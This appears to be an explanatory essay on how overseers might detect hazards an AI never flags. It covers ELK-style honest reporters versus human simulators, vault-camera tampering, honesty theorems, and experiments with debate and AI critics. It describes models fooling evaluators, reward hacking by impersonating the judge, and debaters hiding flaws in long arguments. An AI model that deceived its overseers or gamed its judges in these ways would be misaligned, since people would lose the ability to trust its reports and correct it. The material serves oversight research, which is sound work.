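Under consent-based helpfulness, the model still has to find the danger before it can check whether the user understands it. And if the consequences are too complicated for any person to follow, the condition can never be met, so the system has to withhold the very designs that made it worth building. The narrator's approval also seems a weak safeguard for neighbors who would have to live near other people's warheads. (Explaining the danger has risks of its own, which a later section takes up.)

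### Dangers the model never thinks about

*Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that many people in the AI industry, including a few lab leaders, have argued that an AI couldn't deceive them because they could read its mind. Even if they couldn't follow its plan, they argue, the AI would have to think at least once that deceiving its operators would be useful, and they would notice that thought.

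In 2022, Wentworth argued in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* that an AI could kill people without thinking about how to kill them. His analogy was the Hawaii chaff flower, which nobody planned to wipe out. People were building nearby and probably weren't thinking about the flower much. Wentworth guessed that at least 99% of the extinctions people cause are side effects like this. An AI doing something large, such as designing a fusion power generator, might wipe out people in the same way. Its reasoning would contain no incriminating thought, so the overseer would have to work out the consequences of a very complicated plan unaided.

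Several readers doubted that an AI could take over the world absent-mindedly. One of them, Buck, pointed out that people will be watching for a bid for power, so an AI that succeeds at one has probably thought about what they will notice. Hobson expected a superhuman AI to track every consequence that might be important. Wentworth replied, "Lazy data structures," referring to a programming method that computes a value only when it is needed. Hobson wasn't persuaded, because he thought the AI would need to know how human extinction would affect its own goals.

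These objections have some force against the scenario Wentworth had in mind, in which people stand in the AI's way, but much less against the generator. Nobody resists a supply of cheap electricity. The device can also power a house whether or not it can become a bomb, so a model could do the whole task well without knowing if it can.

Training could make a model much better at designing generators without making it equally good at noticing what else the generators might do. The commenter William_S asked why, if people couldn't get an AI to say whether they would be happy with its plan, they should expect a generator that works instead of one that merely looks convincing. Ramana Kumar answered that developers can get feedback on whether something works, for example from a sensor or a test run, but have no such measurement of whether people will be happy with the outcome. This difference in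 feedback is a reason to doubt that intelligence alone will solve the problem.

A developer could order the model to look for dangers before releasing any design. If the order names a danger, such as mass death, it covers only that danger. If it tells the model to decide which questions matter, overseers can't check the choice without already knowing what deserves attention, as Wentworth objected. A general order could still be worthwhile because it would make a model that had never considered weapons spend some effort on them, and the narrator wouldn't need to know why, though nobody could be sure that the model had searched well.

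### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

The commenter Noosphere89 thought the problem in the garage story was that a very dangerous technology had spread to everyone, not that the model was misaligned. GPT-N did what the narrator asked and made no attempt to seize power. Such a technology could spread even if researchers had solved alignment completely. On this view, the remedies would be to keep the model's weights private and control what released models can do.

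DeepMind's definitions help to test this. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. Mistakes, the unknowing harms mentioned earlier, come directly from a short sequence of outputs. For example, an AI running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't realize the line needs maintenance.

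"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. It covers a model with an instinctive bias and one trained to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. If GPT-N had worked out that the generator could become a bomb and handed over the plans anyway, its behavior would count as misalignment, even if it hid nothing and had no wish to deceive anyone.

The narrator intends no harm. The people who later build warheads do, but they need only the published plans and may never use the model. DeepMind also has a category, structural risks, for harms that involve many people or systems and would have happened even if any one person had behaved differently or any one system had been aligned differently. The garage disaster doesn't belong there either, since one timely warning could have stopped it.

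Four versions of the generator request show where the model's knowledge matters:

| | The model knows about the bomb | The model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **The user knows** | Someone who wants a bomb asks for the generator, and the model recognizes what it could become. This is misuse, and also misalignment if the model knowingly helps against its developer's wishes. | Someone who wants a bomb asks for household power, and the model sees only a generator. This is misuse. |
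| **The user doesn't know** | The narrator wants electricity, and the model hands over the plans without a warning. This is misalignment. | The narrator wants electricity, and the model never considers weapons or wrongly decides that the design is safe. This is closest to a mistake. |

When the model knows about the bomb, the outcome depends on its values, because it has to care enough to refuse or speak up. In the narrator's case, it also depends on honesty, in the wider sense of volunteering what he would want to know. When the model doesn't know, the outcome depends on its diligence and on whether it can find the danger.

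Better values might make a model more diligent, since a model that cares about people has a reason to check for harm, but they can't make it foresee harm it isn't able to recognize. Harms that an AI misses despite trying its hardest seemed basically unavoidable to leogao, even with perfect alignment.

If Wentworth's view is right, preventing misuse becomes partly an alignment problem. If only the model can recognize a dangerous request, no human rule or filter can identify it reliably, so the developer depends on the model to decline it. But the developer can still prevent some misuse by limiting who uses the model, even if neither the developer nor the model knows which answers are dangerous.

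Razied, another commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, wanted to go further and let only the designers use GPT-N, starting with a request to solve alignment. Wentworth agreed that access had to be restricted, since the model could supply plans for warheads that people could build in a garage. But a small group of well-meaning people could still ask for a generator and forget to ask about bombs, and they might not know how to check a proposed solution to alignment. Restricting access keeps out people who want to do harm, but a test of good intentions would not have excluded the scenario's narrator, who meant no harm.

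### When alignment makes misuse easier

Making a model more aligned could also increase misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They argue that a future AI better than people at practically every kind of intellectual work may take power from humanity if it is misaligned, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned one will pursue the goals of whoever controls it, and those people may be thoughtless or malicious.

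Misuse on that scale seems to require alignment. A would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with an AI that ignores instructions, so work that makes AI more obedient also makes it more useful to a dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that some approaches to alignment wouldn't, in principle, increase misuse, but argue that many current techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly do. To reduce the danger from aligned systems, they recommend more robust models, control methods and, above all, good governance.

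Their argument concerns catastrophic power, and much of it assumes that the AI pursues its own goals, which Wentworth's story doesn't require. The argument still shows that the demand for a model to judge danger for itself is ambiguous. A model aligned with the narrator will warn him if it knows about the bomb, because he would want to be told, but a model equally aligned with someone who wants a warhead will help to build it. To treat the two users differently, the model has to give weight to people outside the conversation, even when this means disappointing the user. Wentworth asked for a model of "what-humans-want," which suggests something broader than obedience to one user, but he doesn't explain in the post how the model should decide when people want different things.

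## The view that models must first be made to report what they know

To show why honest reporting should come first, Christiano and colleagues imagined AI systems building a factory in Tanzania too complicated for people to understand. It might be making tiny drones that will kill everyone, and the systems could know this while the people watching did not. Nobody the researchers had spoken to was willing to accept that ignorance permanently. Optimists expected either that honesty would be easy to train, or that developers could rely on weaker systems, whose work people can check piece by piece, until those systems helped them find a better approach.

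### The guarded diamond

The security camera in ARC's example belongs to an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has many devices for stopping thieves, which are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video should get a high rating, and carries it out.

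This search can turn up a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show a false picture. The video gets a high rating because the diamond appears to be on its pedestal. Christiano and colleagues thought installing more cameras was sensible, but doubted it would be enough against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also disliked the idea of continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

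Since the predictor must account for any tampering, they would rather ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works, which is the approach's main attraction for novel hazards. A physicist who couldn't follow the steps from generator to bomb could still ask whether someone could destroy a town with the generator, understand a plain "yes", and keep the plans offline.

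Christiano and colleagues list several signs that a model really knows a fact, one of which is that the fact matters to the task it was trained on. In the vault example, tampering matters to the task of predicting the picture, whereas the possible bomb in the garage example doesn't matter to powering a house. Their approach therefore fits best where a model forecasts what will happen once a design is in use.

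### Two reporters with the same training score

The developer adds a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which answers questions in words and can use everything the predictor has computed. The simplest way to train the reporter is on the easy questions mentioned earlier, such as questions about plans from a weak AI whose tampering would be obvious.

To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". An honest reporter, which they call the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into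 the human's terms.

An evaluation simulator, or "human simulator", takes only the video and the list of actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Whenever people understand the situation, its answers match the honest reporter's. If a plan fools people, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

A simulator can arise without any intent to deceive, because the labels were human judgements and a reporter that predicts them has learned exactly what the data contained.

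### A thousand labeled designs

Suppose that graders correctly label 1,000 designs for household devices as dangerous or safe, and that the model agrees with every label. Both reporters would score 1,000 out of 1,000.

The next design is the fusion generator. The model gives it a 0.9 probability of being dangerous, while the graders, after reading the plans, would give it 0.01. The honest reporter uses the model's probability and answers "dangerous", while the evaluation simulator uses the probability the graders would give and answers "safe". Comparing the two reporters on all 1,000 labeled designs would have shown no difference between them, and neither would comparing them on another million designs that graders understood.

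Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong in a way that the model can learn to predict. Perhaps the graders pass any device with a certificate from a famous laboratory, and 20 of the certified devices are dangerous. The simulator learns to pass certified devices too and scores 100%. The honest reporter calls those 20 devices dangerous and scores 98%. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it now favors the simulator. If the 20 errors were random, they would do less harm, because neither reporter could predict them and both would score 98%.

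Christiano and colleagues thought bad labels were an easier problem than two reporters that both score perfectly. They suggested penalizing an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, training an AI critic to point out how a grader might be mistaken, and discarding labels that have a suspiciously large influence on training. In the example, a critic might persuade the graders to withdraw 15 of the 20 bad labels. The honest reporter would then be right on 980 of the remaining 985, or about 99.5%, but the simulator would still score 100%.

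To favor honesty, training needs some other reason to prefer it. One option is to charge each reporter a cost, *C*, for something other than wrong answers, such as its complexity. Training then looks for the reporter with the lowest value of

number of wrong answers + λ*C*,

where λ sets how heavily the cost counts. If the honest reporter's cost is *C*ₕ and the simulator's is *C*ₛ, the honest reporter wins despite the 20 bad labels when

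λ(*C*ₛ − *C*ₕ) > 20.

If the penalty is sufficiently higher for the simulator, the developer can tolerate some errors in the labels. But it is hard to find a penalty that is always higher for the simulator.

### How the proposals were judged

The report treats the search for a solution as a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training could produce an evaluation simulator instead. One plausible failure, however unlikely, defeats the proposal. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they feared that methods suited to human-level AI might stop working soon after AI passed that level, leaving no time to develop new ones. Their counterexamples are good evidence of where a method could fail, but weak evidence of how often it would.

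### Giving the graders more help

One proposal is to take labels from a trusted operator who knows more than the people watching. The operator runs the vault, tries to fool them, and then reports what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software if they looked. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer will get the label wrong.

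The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor understands the trick, but it fails later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows. A red team could hide dangers in generator designs in the same way. This would teach a reporter to consider everything people can think of, but not dangers that nobody on the team could think of.

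A more ambitious proposal would use AI assistants to improve the graders' understanding. The assistants would speed up ordinary science, explain the results and help people judge designs they could not judge alone. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and that the method works as intended.

Even then, they argue, the graders might fall behind. Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This may give a model some knowledge with far less computation than any process that has to explain each step to a person. Their example is a future version of AlphaFold, which could easily take much less computation to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. A reporter could imitate the best-informed grader that the budget allows, pass every test, and still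 miss a danger that only the predictor understands.

This counterexample depends on their own requirement that a solution use only slightly more computing power than ordinary training. They impose it because a much more expensive solution would give an advantage to developers who skip it. A developer willing to pay many times more might escape the counterexample, so honest reporting would depend partly on money and competition.

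The researchers also consider imitative generalization, which uses gradient descent to improve the graders' picture of the world directly. It searches for the change in people's beliefs that would let them make the best predictions, and graders then label cases using the improved beliefs. But the best beliefs for predicting a video might describe only particles and fields, not diamonds or robbers. Graders could then forecast every pixel without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room. The researchers suspect that people would eventually find the right correspondence between the particles and the diamond, and that it would seem obvious in hindsight, but can't describe a procedure for finding it in every case.

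A newer proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a model to give answers for a range of oversight quality instead of a single standard. In deployment, the developer asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would want. If answers improve steadily as oversight gets stronger, the model may continue the trend. But an ideal evaluator cannot supply any of the training data, so the breaker's earlier answer seems to apply again. The model might respond as an extremely careful human expert would, and such an expert would still approve the generator.

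### Penalizing the simulator

The other proposals leave the labels unchanged and look for a penalty that would favor the honest reporter over the simulator. Penalizing complexity is a natural choice, because the simulator has to contain a complete account of how people reason, whereas the honest reporter needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones.

However, a dictionary can become very long. Suppose that a predictor thinks in terms of low-level physics and someone asks how many people are in a room. The honest reporter has to translate from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to bodies. *C*ₕ can keep rising as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while *C*ₛ stays roughly the same because it depends only on how people think. At some point *C*ₕ overtakes *C*ₛ, and the penalty starts to favor the simulator. This is a problem for detecting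 novel hazards, which are most likely to come from models whose understanding differs most from ours.

Penalizing computation time does somewhat better. The honest reporter can look up conclusions the predictor has already computed, while the simulator must work out from the video what a human would conclude. But if the training questions are easy for a person to work through, the simulator needs a fixed amount of time, and searching a huge predictor could take longer. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones because they couldn't rule out a cleverly chosen set of hard questions on which the honest reporter would always be faster.

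Another version penalizes a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation to answer. The predictor works out that a thief has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show an hour later, so an honest reporter can answer early. The breaker imagines a thief who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is not yet certain. A reporter that answers according to what people will believe can therefore say "safe" before an honest reporter can answer.

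Preferring reporters that work with only one predictor might also help. A reporter that translates is like a dictionary, which is useless for the wrong language, whereas a simulator can work with any predictor because it needs only the predicted video. But a simulator could store a description of its own predictor and give nonsense answers when connected to any other. It would have little to store if the predictor had a short description, just as a few physical laws can describe the behavior of an enormous number of atoms.

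### Checking whether the answers fit together

A reporter's answers may each look reasonable but form a strange pattern together. Suppose two plans for the vault are almost identical and both involve tampering, but people can see it in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, there is good reason to suspect that it is simulating human judgement.

Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. One harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same part of the computer's memory, raises the chance of tampering to 49%, but people don't know this. After that action, the diamond looks safe about half the time.

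People have two explanations for a diamond that looks safe, and no reason to prefer either, so the simulator reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the vault stopped the thief. It gives only a 0.5% chance of both, because one explanation is enough, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The honest reporter gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defense and about 0.5% for both, as expected if the two are independent. An overseer who can't tell which reporter is right in any one case could still notice that the simulator's answers are unexpectedly correlated.

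The breaker replies that a dishonest reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply by adjusting its answers to remove the suspicious pattern. This might be easier than translating honestly from a very large predictor. The researchers call this argument "very far from watertight", and it seems to me the weakest of their counterexamples.

The check needs at least one case in which people recognize the danger. For the generator, that might be a cruder design whose risks a weapons physicist would spot.

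### What the researchers would do in practice

If Christiano and colleagues had a powerful model tomorrow, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data instead of choosing one of these methods. They would treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails on unfamiliar cases will probably give the answer a person would give, so an alarming answer deserves attention even if most reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if training has rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms.

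False alarms could also make the method burdensome. If 50 reporters each independently object to 1% of harmless designs, about 40% of harmless designs will draw at least one objection.

The researchers thought such a combination could plausibly work for simple cases, but expected it to fail for large models that search internally for ways to achieve a goal. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

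### Honesty as the most probable answer

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues turned part of this argument into theorems. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, which links causes to effects with arrows and marks an agent's decisions and reward. In slightly simplified notation, *Y* is the fact in question, such as whether the generator can become a bomb, and *y* is one of its possible values. *D* is the model's answer, and *o* is everything the model observes before answering, such as the plans. *P*ₐ is probability according to the model's own picture of the world, and *P* is probability according to the true picture.

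An answer *D* = *y* is honest if, for every other possible value *y*′,

*P*ₐ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *P*ₐ(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*).

An honest model gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, given what it has observed. In the example above, it assigns 0.9 to "dangerous" and 0.1 to "safe", so it outputs "dangerous".

This definition is awkward for hazards. If the model thought there was a 40% chance of disaster, its honest answer would be "safe", and the overseer would not learn of the risk. Friedl and colleagues point out that a questioner could ask for the probability instead, and that the definition of honesty would then have to change. An overseer deciding whether to publish the plans should ask for the probability.

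Economists and statisticians already have ways to reward people for revealing what they think. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Scoring rules reward forecasters for stating their real probabilities, but someone must know the outcome to calculate the score. According to the paper, neither method solves the problem, because a model must remain honest after training, when no reward depends on its answer.

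### When an honest answer is also true

A model can be honest and wrong for two reasons, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and occasionally makes a bad call that nobody in the same position could have avoided. Another has linesmen who are never wrong, but ignores them because he believes they have taken bribes. The second referee had enough information to make a good decision, but his understanding of the world was faulty.

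Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of error. If the model's observations determine the value of *Y*, there is a level of capability above which its best guess is always correct, so honest answers and truthful answers are the same.

The proof uses an earlier result by Richens and Everitt. Let δ be the average reward that a model loses compared with the best possible behavior. If δ is small under a wide enough range of conditions, the model's picture of the world must be close to the true one, with an error in its probabilities of at most *k*δ for some constant *k*. Because the observations determine the true value, that value has *P* = 1, and the model must give it a probability of at least 1 − *k*δ. If *k*δ is below one half, the model must give the true value a higher probability than any other value.

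The plans and the laws of physics may well determine whether anyone can turn the generator into a bomb, so a sufficiently capable model could know the answer. The theorem gives no such assurance if the danger of a discovery depends on something nobody has measured. It also requires that the model's answer not affect anything else its reward depends on. A real warning might break this condition if it kept the plans offline and the model's reward depended on what happened next.

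Theorem 4.1 makes it reasonable to train for honesty by rewarding true answers, provided that the evaluator knows which answers are true.

### What happens when the evaluator is wrong

Let *E* be the answer that the evaluator considers correct. The model earns a reward of 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues say that the evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, somewhere in training, the value most likely to be true, given the model's observations, differs from the value most likely to be *E*. The mistakes about the 20 certified devices are of this kind.

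Under Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable model is then dishonest. A model is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible reward under every condition in question. Because the reward depends on matching *E*, such a model must give the evaluator's answer even where it believes something else.

This is their strongest result, because it shows that a model with a perfect score must be dishonest, not just that it could be. But real training rarely produces a model that earns every available point. An honest model that earns 98% of them might score well enough that training never changes it, and a theorem about perfect scores doesn't establish whether that will happen. The proof also covers only the conditions in which the evaluator errs, so a model could learn to defer to certificates and still answer honestly about an uncertified generator.

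Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. Let *T* be the training strategy, *S* the set of conditions available for training, and *I* the larger set of all conditions the model might encounter. Suppose the evaluator is right throughout *S* but wrong under some condition σ in *I* but outside *S*. If *T* is indifferent between models that are robustly capable on *S*, then *T* may produce an evaluation simulator.

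The proof compares two goals that a model might have learned: giving the true answer and matching *E*. Within *S* the true answer and the evaluator's answer never differ, so a model with either goal gets full marks, but under σ the answers do differ. The paper's example is a model trained on an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model might have learned to predict the engineer's answer, and it will then approve code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. With a novel hazard, the evaluator is sure to be wrong somewhere outside training, because no expert has recognized the danger.

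### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may produce a simulator, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely that is. A strategy that produced an honest model 99 times out of 100 would be consistent with the theorem.

Indifference is the theorem's most important assumption. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it might produce either one. The conclusion is close to this assumption, because an evaluation simulator is one of the models that gets full marks. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution must give training a reason to prefer the honest model when both have the same score. ARC's penalties try to supply that reason, so the theorem doesn't rule them out, and the case against them still rests on the breaker's counterexamples. A strategy might also stop being indifferent if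 experiments showed that ordinary training tends to produce honest reporters. A later section covers such experiments.

The results don't depend on the model having goals or acting in the world. According to the paper, they also apply to systems that only answer questions, such as the proposed Scientist AI described in the next section.

Theorem 5.2 might not apply to a developer who could examine a model's internal state, because two models that give the same answers can arrive at them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback during training with interpretability methods, which researchers use to try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. In the easiest case, a single artificial neuron would record whether the diamond is in the room, and the developer could read it.

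Christiano and colleagues had warned that access to the model's internals might not be enough. A neuron that seems to track the diamond could instead track whether a person would think the diamond is there. In the hardest cases, a familiar idea such as "diamond" corresponds to an extremely complicated pattern inside the model, and an investigator could find many patterns that seem to fit. Choosing among them would require the kinds of consistency checks and penalties that the breaker attacked. The theorem therefore no longer applies when investigators can see the model's internals, but the counterexamples remain unanswered.

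### Dangers that people have no words for

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. They consider only questions about the value of a variable, not more general questions about what causes what. Asking whether a generator can become a bomb fits this framework well enough, because people already understand what a bomb is. A hazard that depended on unfamiliar concepts would not fit. Friedl and colleagues doubt that it is even clear what an honest answer would be when nothing in the model's picture of the world matches the question.

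Christiano and colleagues accept a similar limit. They imagine people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should tell these people that miasma was present, because that is their word for whatever causes such outbreaks. The method does not require the AI to explain viruses, so the hosts might open the windows but keep spreading the flu by shaking hands.

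The researchers think plain questions have a good chance of being enough, because what people care about most is familiar. The hosts could ask whether their guests will fall ill, and an honest reporter could answer without mentioning miasma or viruses. Many novel hazards would have outcomes that everyone understands even if nobody understands the mechanism, so an overseer could learn of the outcome by asking whether people will die.

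Such questions would not reveal every harm. In one of the report's examples, tiny machines in a person's brain influence choices that would otherwise seem random. The person stays healthy and notices nothing, and the researchers don't expect their method to flag the machines. To deal with such slow manipulation, they suggest comparing many possible futures that look equally good to the person today, and distrusting any in which the person reaches conclusions that are absent from almost all the others. They call this their best guess and say much more work is needed to find out whether it is viable.

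## The view that AI critics or a separate predictor can expose the danger

An honest reporter would let an overseer trust a model's report that a design is dangerous. Two other proposals try to avoid relying on a single model's report. In amplified oversight, AI systems check each other's work and present their findings in a form that people can judge. The second proposal is to build a separate AI system that has no goals of its own and only estimates how likely an action is to cause harm. The action is blocked if the estimate is too high.

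### Feedback from an ideal overseer

Shah and colleagues set a demanding target for amplified oversight. A person's feedback on an AI system's output should be as good as if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on the right decision.

Taken literally, this target could still miss the bomb in Wentworth's story. GPT-N chose its design because the design would power a house, so the danger was not among its reasons. An AI critic is more promising here because it can raise any problem it finds, even one the designer didn't consider.

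Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it did what the client wanted. If an AI critic flags a few lines as faulty, a lawyer can quickly judge whether they are. McAleese and colleagues similarly found that people who used AI critics to review computer code caught more bugs than people working alone.

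But lawyers and programmers already know what a flaw in their field looks like. The physicist reading the generator plans might need a long explanation from the critic before seeing any danger, and might not be able to tell whether it was right. Debate deals with this by having another AI criticize the critic's explanation.

### A debate about the generator

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides who wins. Suppose one copy claims people could turn the generator into a bomb, and the other claims they could not.

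The copy warning of danger divides its claim into three smaller ones: the device holds enough energy to destroy a town, someone could release that energy all at once, and nothing in the design would stop them. The rival accepts the first two but argues that the device would shut itself down. The copy warning of danger then divides its answer into smaller claims about the shutdown mechanism, and the rival disputes one of them. Eventually they disagree about a single calculation or measurement, which the judge can check.

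If every claim divides into five smaller ones and the debate goes six levels deep, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 claims at the bottom, but the judge has to check only one. This is enough if both debaters play well, because each will steer the argument towards the point where its opponent is wrong. In complexity theory terms, a judge limited to fairly short calculations could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE.

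A debate can expose a hazard only if somebody can break the danger into steps that a person can follow. Shah and colleagues accept that some knowledge, such as a statistical pattern that a model has learned from a huge dataset, may not have a short justification in words. A model might rate the generator as dangerous because of such a pattern and be unable to justify the rating to the judge.

At least one copy also has to look for the danger. Debate could help if the model would otherwise neglect to look, since a critic rewarded for finding fault has a reason to think about weapons. It helps less if the model would look but miss the danger, because the debaters are copies of the same model and probably have the same blind spots. If neither can recognize the bomb, the judge will hear a weak case against the generator and approve the generator.

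Finally, refuting a lie has to be easier than getting away with one. For example, a dishonest debater could claim in one branch of the argument that a material is brittle and in another that it is flexible. Barnes and Christiano suggested letting a debater erase its opponent's memory of the debate, ask about the material directly, and hold the opponent to the answer.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

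This kind of cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater knows where the flaw is. Suppose a debater supports the generator's safety with 1,000 small claims, exactly one of which is false. Its opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but can only guess which claim to dispute. If it picks one at random, the judge has a 99.9% chance of checking a true claim and finding nothing wrong. A debater could use the same trick to make a harmless design look dangerous.

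Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a variant of debate called prover-estimator debate to reduce it (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). Shah and colleagues describe the search for a solution as active research. The problem is especially serious for novel hazards because arguments about an unfamiliar machine are likely to be long, and no expert has enough experience of such machines to be suspicious of the conclusion.

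### When a critic helps

In many early debate experiments, researchers hid a text from the judge, so the debaters could help by quoting from it. But the narrator in the garage has the complete plans. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues are closer to his situation because the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The researchers already have a reliable way to check the answers, so they can tell when the judge is wrong.

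They compared this with consultancy, in which the solver argues for its answer and nobody opposes it. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no difference for the other two. Where the critic helped, it did so mainly by reducing the share of wrong answers that the judge approved, which fell by 7 to 10 points.

The successful pairs were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of treating them as one more opinion. Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. With a novel hazard, the critic is by assumption better than the judge, so the difficulty is whether the judge can check the critic's claims. A judge can run a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but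 checking a claim about the generator might require months of calculation or a dangerous experiment.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent criticism provided most of the benefit, so overseers may not need long debates. However, these puzzles may have been simple enough for the judge to check the criticism directly. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about arguments with thousands of branches.

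### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people in five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote debates about scientific and technological developments that most of the public knows little about. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, and one question was whether it raises safety concerns. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

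Before reading a debate, 41.3% of individual judges chose the correct statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Among judges who instead questioned a single AI advocate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but almost nine points of it only brought judges up to the 50% expected from guessing.

Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Individual judges' confidence was also informative. In a larger sample that included judges from the group experiment, 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, but only 27.6% of all answers met that threshold.

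Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaced human judges with cheaper AI ones could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts after the debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. When the seven judges were drawn from different models, those in a correct minority switched 11.1% of the time and those in a mistaken minority 27.8%. The first judge to accept a warning about a novel hazard will probably be in the minority, so a panel of identical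 models would be a poor choice.

Experts already knew the answers to all the questions, and Claude had probably read those answers in training. The experiments show that debate can sometimes pass expert knowledge to people who lack it. A warning about the generator would have to persuade the experts too.

### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

How an AI presents its findings can also affect how well people judge them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and the AI judged the rest.

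Accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when the raters checking those 280 sentences saw the search results and quotations the AI had found. When they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. In later experiments, raters who had improved with practice no longer benefited from the evidence, and the AI's verdicts made them less accurate.

This gives the generator a reason to show the overseer a calculation to check before showing the word "dangerous". But on the 280 difficult sentences, people scored 71.3% even without help, against the AI's 60.5%, and they could look things up online. A search would not find a warning about a novel hazard, because nobody has written about it.

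### Critics trained to win

A developer could train critics to be better at exposing flaws, but the reward has to depend on somebody's judgement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, both as a solver and as a critic of the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. For example, if it accepted a solution six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure the results.

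Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or adding similar false commentary in about 90% of its solutions, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered a little under half of the difference. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak during training, which matters because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop.

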